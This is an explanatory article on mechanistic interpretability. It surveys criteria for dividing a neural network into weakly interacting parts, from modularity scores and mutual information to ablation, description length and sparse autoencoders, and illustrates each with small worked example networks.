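# Dividing a neural network into separable parts when its structure is not known in advance

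## What it means to divide a network into parts, and why start without a hypothesis

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the steps the network uses to compute its outputs, so it can predict the shape of a protein or the next word of a sentence without its developers knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps. One way is to divide the network's computation into parts that affect one another only weakly, so that a person can study each part more or less by itself. The components that engineers designed mostly turn out to be poor candidates for these parts, so researchers are interested in methods for finding the parts without a list of them in advance.

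### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The simplest networks pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

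Two neurons are enough for a network worth taking apart. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The second is zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case it cancels the count.

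Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which all layers pass information to one another.

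A layer has an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), a head adds the vector $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream at position $i$. Here $x_j$ is the stream at an earlier or equal position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of weights, and the $a_{i,j}$ are shares that sum to one and that the head computes anew for each text. The feedforward block processes each position separately. It contains neurons like the two above, and each neuron adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

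Since every block only adds, the final vector is the sum of the token's original vector and one term for each head and each feedforward block. This sum doesn't divide the network into separate parts, because what each head or feedforward block adds depends on what earlier blocks added. The architecture allows separate channels but doesn't guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that heads typically work in small subspaces of 64 or 128 dimensions and can easily add their results to disjoint subspaces, in which case they do not interact. They also pointed out that room in the stream is scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the later layers.

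The individual numbers in the stream are not natural units either, because one can rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. The non-linear function inside the feedforward block breaks this symmetry, which makes single neurons better candidates. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that many neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse.

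### Ablation and attribution

The direct way to learn what a part contributes is to remove it and look at the output, which researchers call ablation. In the XOR network, setting $h_2$ to zero raises the output for the input (1,1) from 0 to 2 and changes nothing for the other three inputs, so the second neuron seems to matter for one input only. But replacing $h_2$ with its average over the four inputs, 0.25, makes every output wrong, including the one for (0,0), where the neuron was already inactive. Whether the neuron appears to matter for that input therefore depends on the replacement value.

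Zero and the mean are standard replacements for an activation. A third is the activation from a different input, and copying it in is called activation patching. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model runs on "the capital of Italy is", and activations from that run are copied into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied activations carry information about which country is in question. The test doesn't detect information that the two runs share, such as that the answer should be a city. Ferrando and colleagues also note that zeros and random noise can push a network into states it never enters in ordinary use, and that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes it look less important than it was.

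Each ablation requires a run of the model, and a large model has far too many components to test one by one. Attribution estimates the effect of an ablation with less computation. It multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, by the amount the ablation would change that activation. One such method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection between components using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once.

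However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. At the input (1,1), the XOR output has a gradient of −1 with respect to each input, so the gradient estimate is that switching both off would raise the output from 0 to 2. The output actually stays at 0. Integrated gradients refines the method by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline input to the actual one. With (0,0) as the baseline, the scores correctly add up to the total change in output, which is 0, but each input scores zero even though switching off either one alone changes the output. Attribution is therefore good for shortlisting parts, but the final judgement should rest on ablation.

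### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) described when a complex system can be divided into parts, long before anyone tried this on neural networks. In a nearly decomposable system, the interactions within each subsystem are strong, and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period and depends on them only in aggregate over a long period.

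Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon writes the heat flow as a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of difference. With eight cubicles in three rooms, all the large entries fall into three square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than a small number $\varepsilon$. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, three temperatures, one per room, are as good a description of the building as all eight cubicle temperatures.

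The idea is attractive for neural networks because, if a network's matrix of interactions had such blocks, a researcher could work out one block in detail and represent the rest by a few summary quantities. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) defines modules much as Simon did, as subsystems with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Salatiello adds that modules typically specialise in a function. This needs separate evidence, because a tightly linked group of neurons may not do anything a person would recognise as one job.

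Simon's account does not transfer smoothly to neural networks, for two reasons. First, his propositions are about behavior over time, and a single pass through a feedforward network has no long run in which anything settles. "Weak interaction" therefore has to mean something else, such as that changing one part barely alters what another computes. Second, physics determines the heat coefficients, but for a network someone has to choose whether the matrix entries are weights, correlations between activations, attributions or the effects of ablation.

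Simon also warned that nearly decomposable matrices describe "vanishingly few systems out of all those that are thinkable", though he thought such systems were common in nature. Experiments would have to show whether training favours them.

### Starting from a guess

Most interpretability work begins with something the researcher already has in mind. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as finding components for given roles.

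The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it, since probes detect correlation. Probes are also limited to concepts for which someone has labelled data.

Circuit discovery starts from a task. The researcher collects examples, scores every component or connection by ablation or attribution, and keeps those with high scores as the "circuit" for the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that averaging the scores over all the examples and returning a single circuit assumes, without testing, that one mechanism performs the whole task. If a model added small numbers in one way and large numbers in another, the average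 would blend the two mechanisms into a circuit that describes neither. Sharkey and colleagues cite earlier work consistent with this concern, in which circuits that matched a model well on average over a task matched it poorly on individual examples.

Causal abstraction is stricter, because the researcher writes down a whole algorithm with its intermediate variables and looks for the network activations that hold each one. To test each choice of activations, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations that supposedly hold a variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output is what the algorithm would give with the same variable swapped. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass this test. A score of 100% seems to prove that the network runs the algorithm.

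An algorithm can match a network perfectly without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 places. A researcher who had tested only one would have seen a perfect score and no sign of the other. The study counted 56 formulas for XOR within its limit on depth, so there were many more candidates to test.

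*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) went further, proving that if the map between activations and variables can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, reached 100% on a task of working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. A sufficiently flexible map can perform the computation itself, so a match doesn't show that the network performs it. Restricting the map to linear functions blocks this result, but it assumes something about how networks store information. It also doesn't make the answer unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their many perfect matches using only subsets of neurons.

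A confirmed guess shows that the network is compatible with one account under one kind of map, but not how that account compares with those nobody tried. That may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether some set of activations encodes which country a sentence mentions. But learning how an unfamiliar network is organised this way depends too much on which accounts the researcher thinks to test.

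### Starting from the structure

Networks can learn solutions that people would not think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Researchers studying a network that predicts protein structure have no human procedure to use as a template.

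In a structure-first method, researchers choose a general criterion for what a part is, run an algorithm to find whatever meets it, and then investigate what the parts do. For example, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, presents a method for splitting a network's weights into components using criteria that don't refer to any task or concept. The components should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

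Dividing a network without a starting hypothesis still misses any mechanism that does not fit the criterion used to divide it. If that criterion depends on data, the method also misses mechanisms that the data never activate. It can also return groups with no intelligible function.

Locating something first and interpreting it afterwards doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In the same small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each sub-network had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. There can be so many because a single neuron can match more than one gate. The neuron $h_1$ above, for example, takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. When Méloux and colleagues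 widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000.

These sub-networks were counted because they reproduced a behaviour, so the count does not directly test methods that divide a network by its internal connections. The networks were also tiny, and training them on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Networks that learn more tasks may therefore have fewer explanations. Still, when someone claims to have found *the* parts of a network, it is reasonable to ask how many other divisions would have passed the same test.

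### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages: decomposition, description and validation. The researcher first breaks the network into parts, then proposes what activates each part and what that part changes downstream, and finally tests the proposal by using it to predict something, such as which outputs will fail under an ablation. If the prediction fails, the researcher tries a new description or a new decomposition. Structure-first work therefore also uses hypotheses about function, but it introduces them at the second stage, after drawing the boundaries between parts, whereas hypothesis-first work uses them to draw those boundaries.

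Finding parts is circular in that it requires a criterion for what counts as a part, and that criterion partly determines which parts are found. Simon's threshold $\varepsilon$ is an example. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the strength of a covalent bond, a chemical system divides into molecules, but if it is lower, weaker bonds join some of those molecules into larger units. Simon left open whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we miss the aspects that are not.

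Sharkey and colleagues write about carving networks at their joints. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that there may be no single correct way to divide a network. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the useful division depends on what one wants to explain or control. This seems right, but it doesn't make every division useful. Simon's building can sensibly be divided into rooms or cubicles, but a grouping that takes one cubicle from each room is a bad one for predicting temperatures.

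The circularity is manageable in practice if the evidence for a division is independent of the criterion that produced it. A clustering algorithm set to find ten groups will return ten even from random weights, so a researcher needs to check whether the groups are better separated than those from a randomised network. A researcher who used connection strengths to draw the boundaries can test them with ablation or the network's behaviour on unusual inputs, but not by measuring the connection strengths again. It also helps to try a method first on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Goodfire did this with its weight-splitting method, and acknowledged that it had tested the method only on models where it knew what to look for.

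## Deciding what counts as a separate part

In Simon's building, physics determined which walls mattered. For a neural network, someone has to choose which quantity the division should keep small. It could be the strength of the connections between parts, the information they share, the harm that damaging one part does to another's function, the overlap between the inputs they handle, or the length of the network description that the division allows. These criteria can give different answers even for a network with two hidden neurons.

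Take a network that copies two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to two outputs. Its hidden layer mixes them,

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and its output layer undoes the mixing:

$$y_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2} = x_2.$$

Apart from the sign of $h_2$, the hidden layer holds the inputs rotated by 45 degrees. The network has two paths that never interact, since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $y_2$ only on $x_2$, but both paths use both neurons. The path for $x_1$ runs through the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in the hidden layer's activation space, and the path for $x_2$ through $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Dividing the hidden layer into these paths is clearly better than dividing it into its neurons.

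### Few strong connections between groups

The most widely used score comes from the study of networks in general, such as food webs. Newman and Girvan's *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* defines the modularity $Q$ of a division of a graph into groups as

$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right),$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the fraction of all edges that link group $i$ to group $j$, and $a_i = \sum_j e_{ij}$ is the fraction of edge ends that lie in group $i$. The $e_{ii}$ terms add up to the share of edges inside groups. The $a_i^2$ terms add up to the share one would expect if the edges ignored the groups. Without the subtraction, the best division would be a single group containing everything, which has 100% of its edges inside. With it, that division scores zero. The paper gives about 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with strong communities. With two groups of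 equal size the maximum is 0.5.

To apply $Q$ to a neural network, a researcher can treat neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths. In the two-path network, all eight weights have the same absolute value, $1/\sqrt2$. Putting $x_1$, $h_1$ and $y_1$ in one group and the rest in the other leaves half the weight inside groups, as expected by chance, so $Q=0$. No other grouping does better, because each hidden neuron has equally strong links to every input and output. Without the rotation, $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$. The network still computes the same function through the same two independent paths, but $Q$ rises to 0.5. A low $Q$ can therefore mean that the parts interact, or only that they don't correspond to separate groups of neurons.

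Maximising $Q$ can also miss small modules, even when they are unmistakable, as Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection*. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) gives a threshold. In a graph with $|E|$ edges, the method cannot resolve a group with fewer than $\sqrt{|E|/2}$ internal edges. For a network with two million connections, the threshold is 1,000 internal connections. Suitable edge weights can improve the resolution, but $Q$ alone is not a reliable way to find a small mechanism in a large network.

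### Little shared information

In "What Is The True Name of Modularity?", a 2022 LessWrong post, Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin make a more basic complaint about $Q$, which is that it measures wiring when what matters is what passes along the wires. A "true name" here is a definition that keeps working in new cases. They argue that graph measures are instead ad hoc proxies, which happen to work in familiar cases. For example, a neuron that never activates can have large weights, and these affect $Q$ although nothing passes through them. The normalised cut, a related graph score, ignores the constants that neurons add to their inputs, which can decide whether a neuron activates at all. Scores of this kind also depend on the architecture, so a version that suits an image network may not work for a transformer.

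The authors wanted a measure of information flow instead. The natural starting point is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

$$I(B;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid B) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c\mid b)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid b)}{P(c)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Suppose each input of the two-path network is an independent fair coin toss, $+1$ or $-1$. The two paths then share no information. The two neurons share one bit, because on every input exactly one of them is zero, so $h_1$ determines whether $h_2$ is zero. By this criterion, the paths are the better division, which is the correct result.

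If the tosses instead agree 19 times out of 20, the information that the paths share rises to 0.71 bits, and the information that the neurons share falls to 0.29 bits. Changing $x_1$ still has no effect on $y_2$. Only the data has changed, but the neurons now look like the better division.

McDougall, Bushnaq and Griffin give a more realistic case, a network that counts the ducks in an image and separately counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts share a lot of information even if the network computes them entirely separately. Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input doesn't help, because every activation in an ordinary network is a fixed function of the input. Knowing the input removes all uncertainty, so the subtraction always leaves zero. In the post's example, the input is 345,789, one part divides it by three, and another adds the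 result to the original number. The corrected measure is zero even though the second part uses the first part's output. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) had already used simple causal graphs to show that neither mutual information nor conditional mutual information is a suitable measure of causal strength in general.

### Information flow under intervention

The post's remedy is to break the dependence on the input by force. The researcher runs the network on the training data, sets part $B$ to values it would not normally take for those inputs, and records how part $C$ responds. The proposed measure is

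$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P\big(c \mid do(B=b)\big)\,\log_2 \frac{P\big(c \mid do(B=b)\big)}{P(c)},$$

where $do(B=b)$, notation from the theory of causal inference, means that someone sets $B$ to $b$ instead of merely observing it there. The values $b$ come from $B$'s usual distribution but no longer have anything to do with the input. In the two-path network, overwriting the path for $x_1$ leaves the distribution of $y_2$ as it was, so every logarithm is $\log_2 1 = 0$. The flow from that path to $y_2$ is zero however strongly the inputs correlate, which is the right answer.

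The formula can give an infinite flow for the neurons. With coin-toss inputs, setting $h_1$ to zero when both inputs are $+1$ makes $y_2$ zero, a value it never takes in normal operation, so the denominator $P(c)$ is zero. An older measure, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008, avoids this. In the form that *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives, the denominator is the average of $P(c \mid do(B=b))$ over the values of $b$, instead of the observed $P(c)$. For independent coin tosses, this measure gives a flow of 0.53 bits from $h_1$ to $y_2$. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that the measure has a direction, unlike mutual information, and that it becomes ordinary mutual information if the interventions are removed.

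The post presents its version as tentative. It offers no proof, tests the idea only on a coin-toss thought experiment, and does not settle how to handle parts that span several layers and exchange information both ways. The least certain part is which values to set $B$ to.

In the comments, one reader asked how anyone would apply the formula to a real network, since it is hard to estimate a probability distribution over many activations. According to the reply, the relevant distribution is the one the training data produce, so there is no underlying distribution to estimate, and it is enough to count how often each value occurs over about one pass through that data. The reply acknowledged that counting would give a biased answer if the aim were to learn about a wider population of inputs. It also allowed for testing unusual inputs, and a follow-up suggested comparing the results on training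 data with those on random noise.

Counting how often states occur is adequate for estimating the mutual information between two neurons, but not between two modules. The post's plan was to sort each activation into about ten buckets. A group of 20 neurons then has $10^{20}$ possible states, so states will rarely repeat in any dataset. When none repeats, counting gives the highest possible mutual information for every pair of groups, whether or not they are connected.

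Another commenter suggested training an auxiliary network to predict some activations from others. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) used a related technique in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, training a second network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between two groups of neurons. They penalised this shared information while training small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. The resulting networks were clearly modular in the correlations between their neurons' activations but only moderately modular in their weights, so a researcher's estimate of how modular a network is depends on which of the two they measure.

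Even a perfect measure of flow would not by itself measure modularity. The post suggests dividing the network in two in every possible way, measuring the exchange between the two parts each time, and taking the ratio of the average exchange to the smallest. Because 100 neurons can be divided in about $6\times10^{29}$ ways, it proposes sampling the divisions and guiding the search with proxies that are faster to compute, perhaps including $Q$. It leaves undecided how to treat very lopsided divisions, where little is exchanged simply because one part is tiny. It also reconsiders whether modules should be built from neurons at all. The two-path network suggests this doubt is justified, because a search over groups of neurons would never find the correct division.

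The post's criticism of graph scores and plain mutual information is convincing, but the replacement it proposes is unfinished and hard to compute at the scale of a module.

### Separate effects of damage

Interventions can also test whether parts $A$ and $B$ are separate, without estimating any probabilities. One removes $A$ and checks that $A$'s function gets worse while $B$'s does not, then does the reverse. If $\Delta_B(A)$ is the change in $B$'s function after removing $A$, then $\Delta_B(A)$ should be small compared with $\Delta_A(A)$, and $\Delta_A(B)$ small compared with $\Delta_B(B)$.

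With the input $(3,1)$, the two-path network outputs $(3,1)$. Setting $h_1$ to zero changes this to $(1,-1)$, so both outputs are wrong by 2. Removing the direction that carries $x_1$ gives $(0,1)$, so $y_1$ is wrong by 3 and $y_2$ is unchanged. The criterion identifies the paths, even when the inputs are correlated. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue more generally in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron and still leave them separable. They therefore look for functions that they can damage independently at three levels: in sets of neurons, in rotated directions, and in directions that need not be at right angles.

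Applying this criterion requires a list of functions to check for damage. The two-path network's two outputs provide that list, but a language model has only one output, the scores for the next token. Researchers therefore have to choose which functions to compare, such as grammar and meaning, which brings back some of the guesswork that structure-first methods are meant to avoid.

Backup parts are another difficulty. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses an artificial system of 24 components built with a known organisation. It includes three redundant pairs, in which either member can do the job alone, and three complementary pairs, which work only while both members are intact. Removing one member of a redundant pair does little harm, so a researcher who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing either member of a complementary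 pair does the full damage, so testing them separately counts the same loss twice. Removing components in pairs reveals both arrangements. Some methods for splitting weights go further and require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination.

Causal modelling has a weaker notion that also goes by the name of modularity. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) states it for variables $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with direct causes $Pa_j$. If someone changes the mechanism behind $x_i$, the new joint distribution is

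$$\tilde p(x_i \mid \widetilde{Pa}_i)\prod_{j\neq i} p(x_j \mid Pa_j),$$

so all the other mechanisms stay as they were. Turning on a hose makes the ground wet but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. Every feedforward network satisfies this condition neuron by neuron, since one can rewrite the rule for $h_1$ without touching the rule for $h_2$. The condition makes ablation possible, but it cannot tell a researcher where to draw the boundaries.

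### Separate use and short descriptions

Parts may also count as separate because different inputs call on them. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) has a score for this, which it applies to networks that compress their input into a few numbers, called latent dimensions. With $D$ latent dimensions and $G$ groups of input features,

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} \frac{H(R_{\cdot d})}{\log G},$$

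where $R_{\cdot d}$ describes how dimension $d$'s response is spread over the groups. $M$ is 1 if each dimension responds to one group only, and 0 if every dimension responds equally to all of them. In the two-path network, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the groups, each neuron responds equally to both, so $M=0$ for the neurons. For the paths, $M=1$.

The groups can also be sets of whole inputs, such as images of animals and images of vehicles. The score then depends heavily on the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never zero, every input activates both paths, so no group of inputs will activate only one path, even though the two are completely independent.

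The last criterion is that the best division gives the shortest total description of the network. Statisticians call this minimum description length, and for a network it means minimising something like

$$L(\text{parts}) + \sum_{x} L(\text{parts in use on } x) + L(\text{remaining errors}),$$

where each $L$ is a length in bits. Parts that rarely work together help to keep the total down, because the description of each input can leave most of them out. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, an early method for splitting weights that its co-author Lee Sharkey discusses on AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), turns the same idea into workable training objectives.

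The two-path network has eight non-zero weights when described neuron by neuron. When described by paths, it has four connections of strength one, plus one angle that specifies where the paths lie. The path description is shorter here, even with the angle included. But in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a general rotation takes 499,500 numbers to specify, which could cancel the saving.

What counts as a separate part also depends on the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then $h_2$ is always zero, and the shortest description of the network's behaviour is a single path that copies $h_1/\sqrt2$ to both outputs. This description merges two paths that would give different outputs if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differed. The result also depends on the coding scheme and on how much error is tolerable. *a framing for interpretability* describes compression as choosing a signal to keep and discarding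 the rest as noise.

### Specialisation and modularity

Specialisation describes what a part does, while modularity describes how weakly it is coupled to the other parts. Many writers use "module" to imply both. Samuels (2026) writes in *Modularity* that cognitive scientists typically use the word for a component that is both distinct and specialised. Barrett and Kurzban, in a passage in *Allocating structure to function*, go further and treat functional specialisation as what distinguishes a module.

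A commenter on another post in the same LessWrong series worried that the post treated specialisation and clustering as the same thing. Heart cells specialise in pumping, the commenter noted, but they sit together for practical reasons. If the body could teleport oxygen and sugar, they might as well be scattered at random. Bushnaq replied that the two ideas are "intimately connected, though not synonymous", and that the task is to explain why separate functions so often end up in separate clusters. Bushnaq argued that physical distance can't be the whole explanation, because networks on computers are sometimes modular without it.

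A system can be modular without being specialised, and vice versa. Two identical copies of a network with their outputs averaged are perfectly modular but not specialised at all. In the XOR network from the previous section, the second neuron is specialised to detect when both inputs are 1. But its output serves only to correct the first neuron's count, so neither neuron computes anything useful about XOR on its own.

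Trained networks can also be modular without being specialised. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons, each of which received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so the modules needed to exchange only about one bit. The experimenters controlled the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules, which fixes the modularity at

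$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, scored a module's specialisation as $(m_{\text{own}} - m_{\text{other}})/(m_{\text{own}} + m_{\text{other}})$. Here $m$ could be, for instance, how accurately a small readout can identify each digit from that module's activations. A module that carries equal information about both digits scores zero.

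The modules specialised only weakly even when $Q$ was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5, and specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached the maximum. This is understandable because $Q=0.4$ still allows about 69 connections in each direction between the modules, far more than they need to pass one bit. The modules also did not specialise when the two digits were strongly correlated. These were toy networks, but they show that a fairly high $Q$ is not evidence of a division of labour.

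In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks to keep their weights inside clusters. In an image classifier, the clusters specialised in particular classes, but so did clusters in a network trained without this constraint. In a small language model trained on chemistry problems, they found hardly any specialisation with or without it. Anyone who wants parts that are both separate and meaningful therefore has to measure both properties.

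| Criterion | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Few strong connections between groups ($Q$) | The units are the right ones, and large weights mean strong influence | Rotated paths; weights that carry no signal; small groups in large networks |
| Little shared information | Parts that vary together are communicating | Correlated inputs; groups too large for reliable estimates |
| Little information flow under intervention | The researcher can choose sensible values to set | Values that never occur in normal use; the cost of searching all divisions |
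| Separate effects of damage | Someone can list the functions to check | Backup parts, if the researcher removes only one at a time |
| Separate use across inputs | Different inputs call on different parts | Independent parts that are always active together |
| Shortest total description | A coding scheme and a tolerable level of error | Separate paths whose inputs always agree in the data; rotations that are costly to describe |

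## Choosing the units: neurons, rotated directions or learned features

A grouping algorithm can only sort the units it is given, so a poor choice of units can hide a clean division. In the two-path network, no grouping of the neurons reveals the division, but any grouping algorithm will find it if the units are the paths. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, compares a network's neurons or directions to the variables of a computer program. Someone reverse-engineering a compiled program likewise has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables before the instructions make sense.

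Neurons are the obvious units. Researchers can also rotate the axes of activation space, which gives at most as many new directions as the space has dimensions. Or they can train a second network to find "features", which usually outnumber the dimensions. The right choice depends on how networks store information, and in 2026 several research groups challenged the standard view of this.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

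A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known one in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One possible cause is that the network's features don't line up with the neuron axes. For example, each hidden neuron in the two-path network responds to both inputs, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two directions that respond to one input each.

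Superposition is a different explanation, which no rotation can fix. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart,

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

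store the sum $h = f_1v_1 + f_2v_2 + f_3v_3$, and read each feature back as $\max(0,\ v_i\cdot h)$. If only $f_1$ is active, with value 1, the three readings before the maximum are 1, −½ and −½, so the layer recovers all three values exactly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 1, each reads as ½. If all three are 1, they cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works as long as the features are rarely active together. With more dimensions there is room for very many directions that are almost at right angles, so the interference can be much smaller.

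The activation of the first neuron in this layer rises with $f_1$ and falls with $f_2$ and $f_3$, so the neuron is polysemantic. Any other pair of axes would also mix the three features. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to learned features.

### Learned features and their problems

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, it first computes

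$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$ and $g$ is a non-linear function, traditionally one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat x$. Training typically minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$, so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activations while keeping most features at zero. In the three-feature example it could recover $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a feedforward block's output from its input.

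The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained autoencoders with about 2,000 to 100,000 features on a language model with only 512 neurons. The features were much easier to understand than the neurons, but they have several problems as units for dividing a network.

One problem with learned features is that autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Tracing a mechanism across layers requires several autoencoders, which can make the predictions even worse. Researchers often keep the missing part as an "error term", but nobody can interpret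 that term, and it may contain part of the mechanism.

Another problem is feature splitting, in which one feature can break up into several narrower ones when a researcher trains a larger autoencoder. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of features as a "knob" for adjusting the resolution at which we see the model. That is convenient for browsing, but it means the number of units is not a fact about the network. A cluster of closely related features may be a real module or a single feature that a larger autoencoder split. Absorption can also occur, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific one has taken over. A feature for animals might then not fire for dogs, and its connections would give a misleading picture of how the network handles animals.

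Learned features also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders of different sizes, each from more than one random starting point. About 30% of features had a close match in another run when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only about 2% did when they had a million. A division built on features without a close match would partly depend on chance.

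It is hard to judge how serious these problems are without a network whose true units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model for this purpose, with wide feedforward blocks in which only a few neurons may be active at once. This forces the neurons to specialise, so they can be treated as the true units. Transcoder features had 52.6% higher cosine similarity to the true neuron vectors than sparse autoencoder features did. Imitating a computation therefore seems to identify its units better than reconstructing its output alone.

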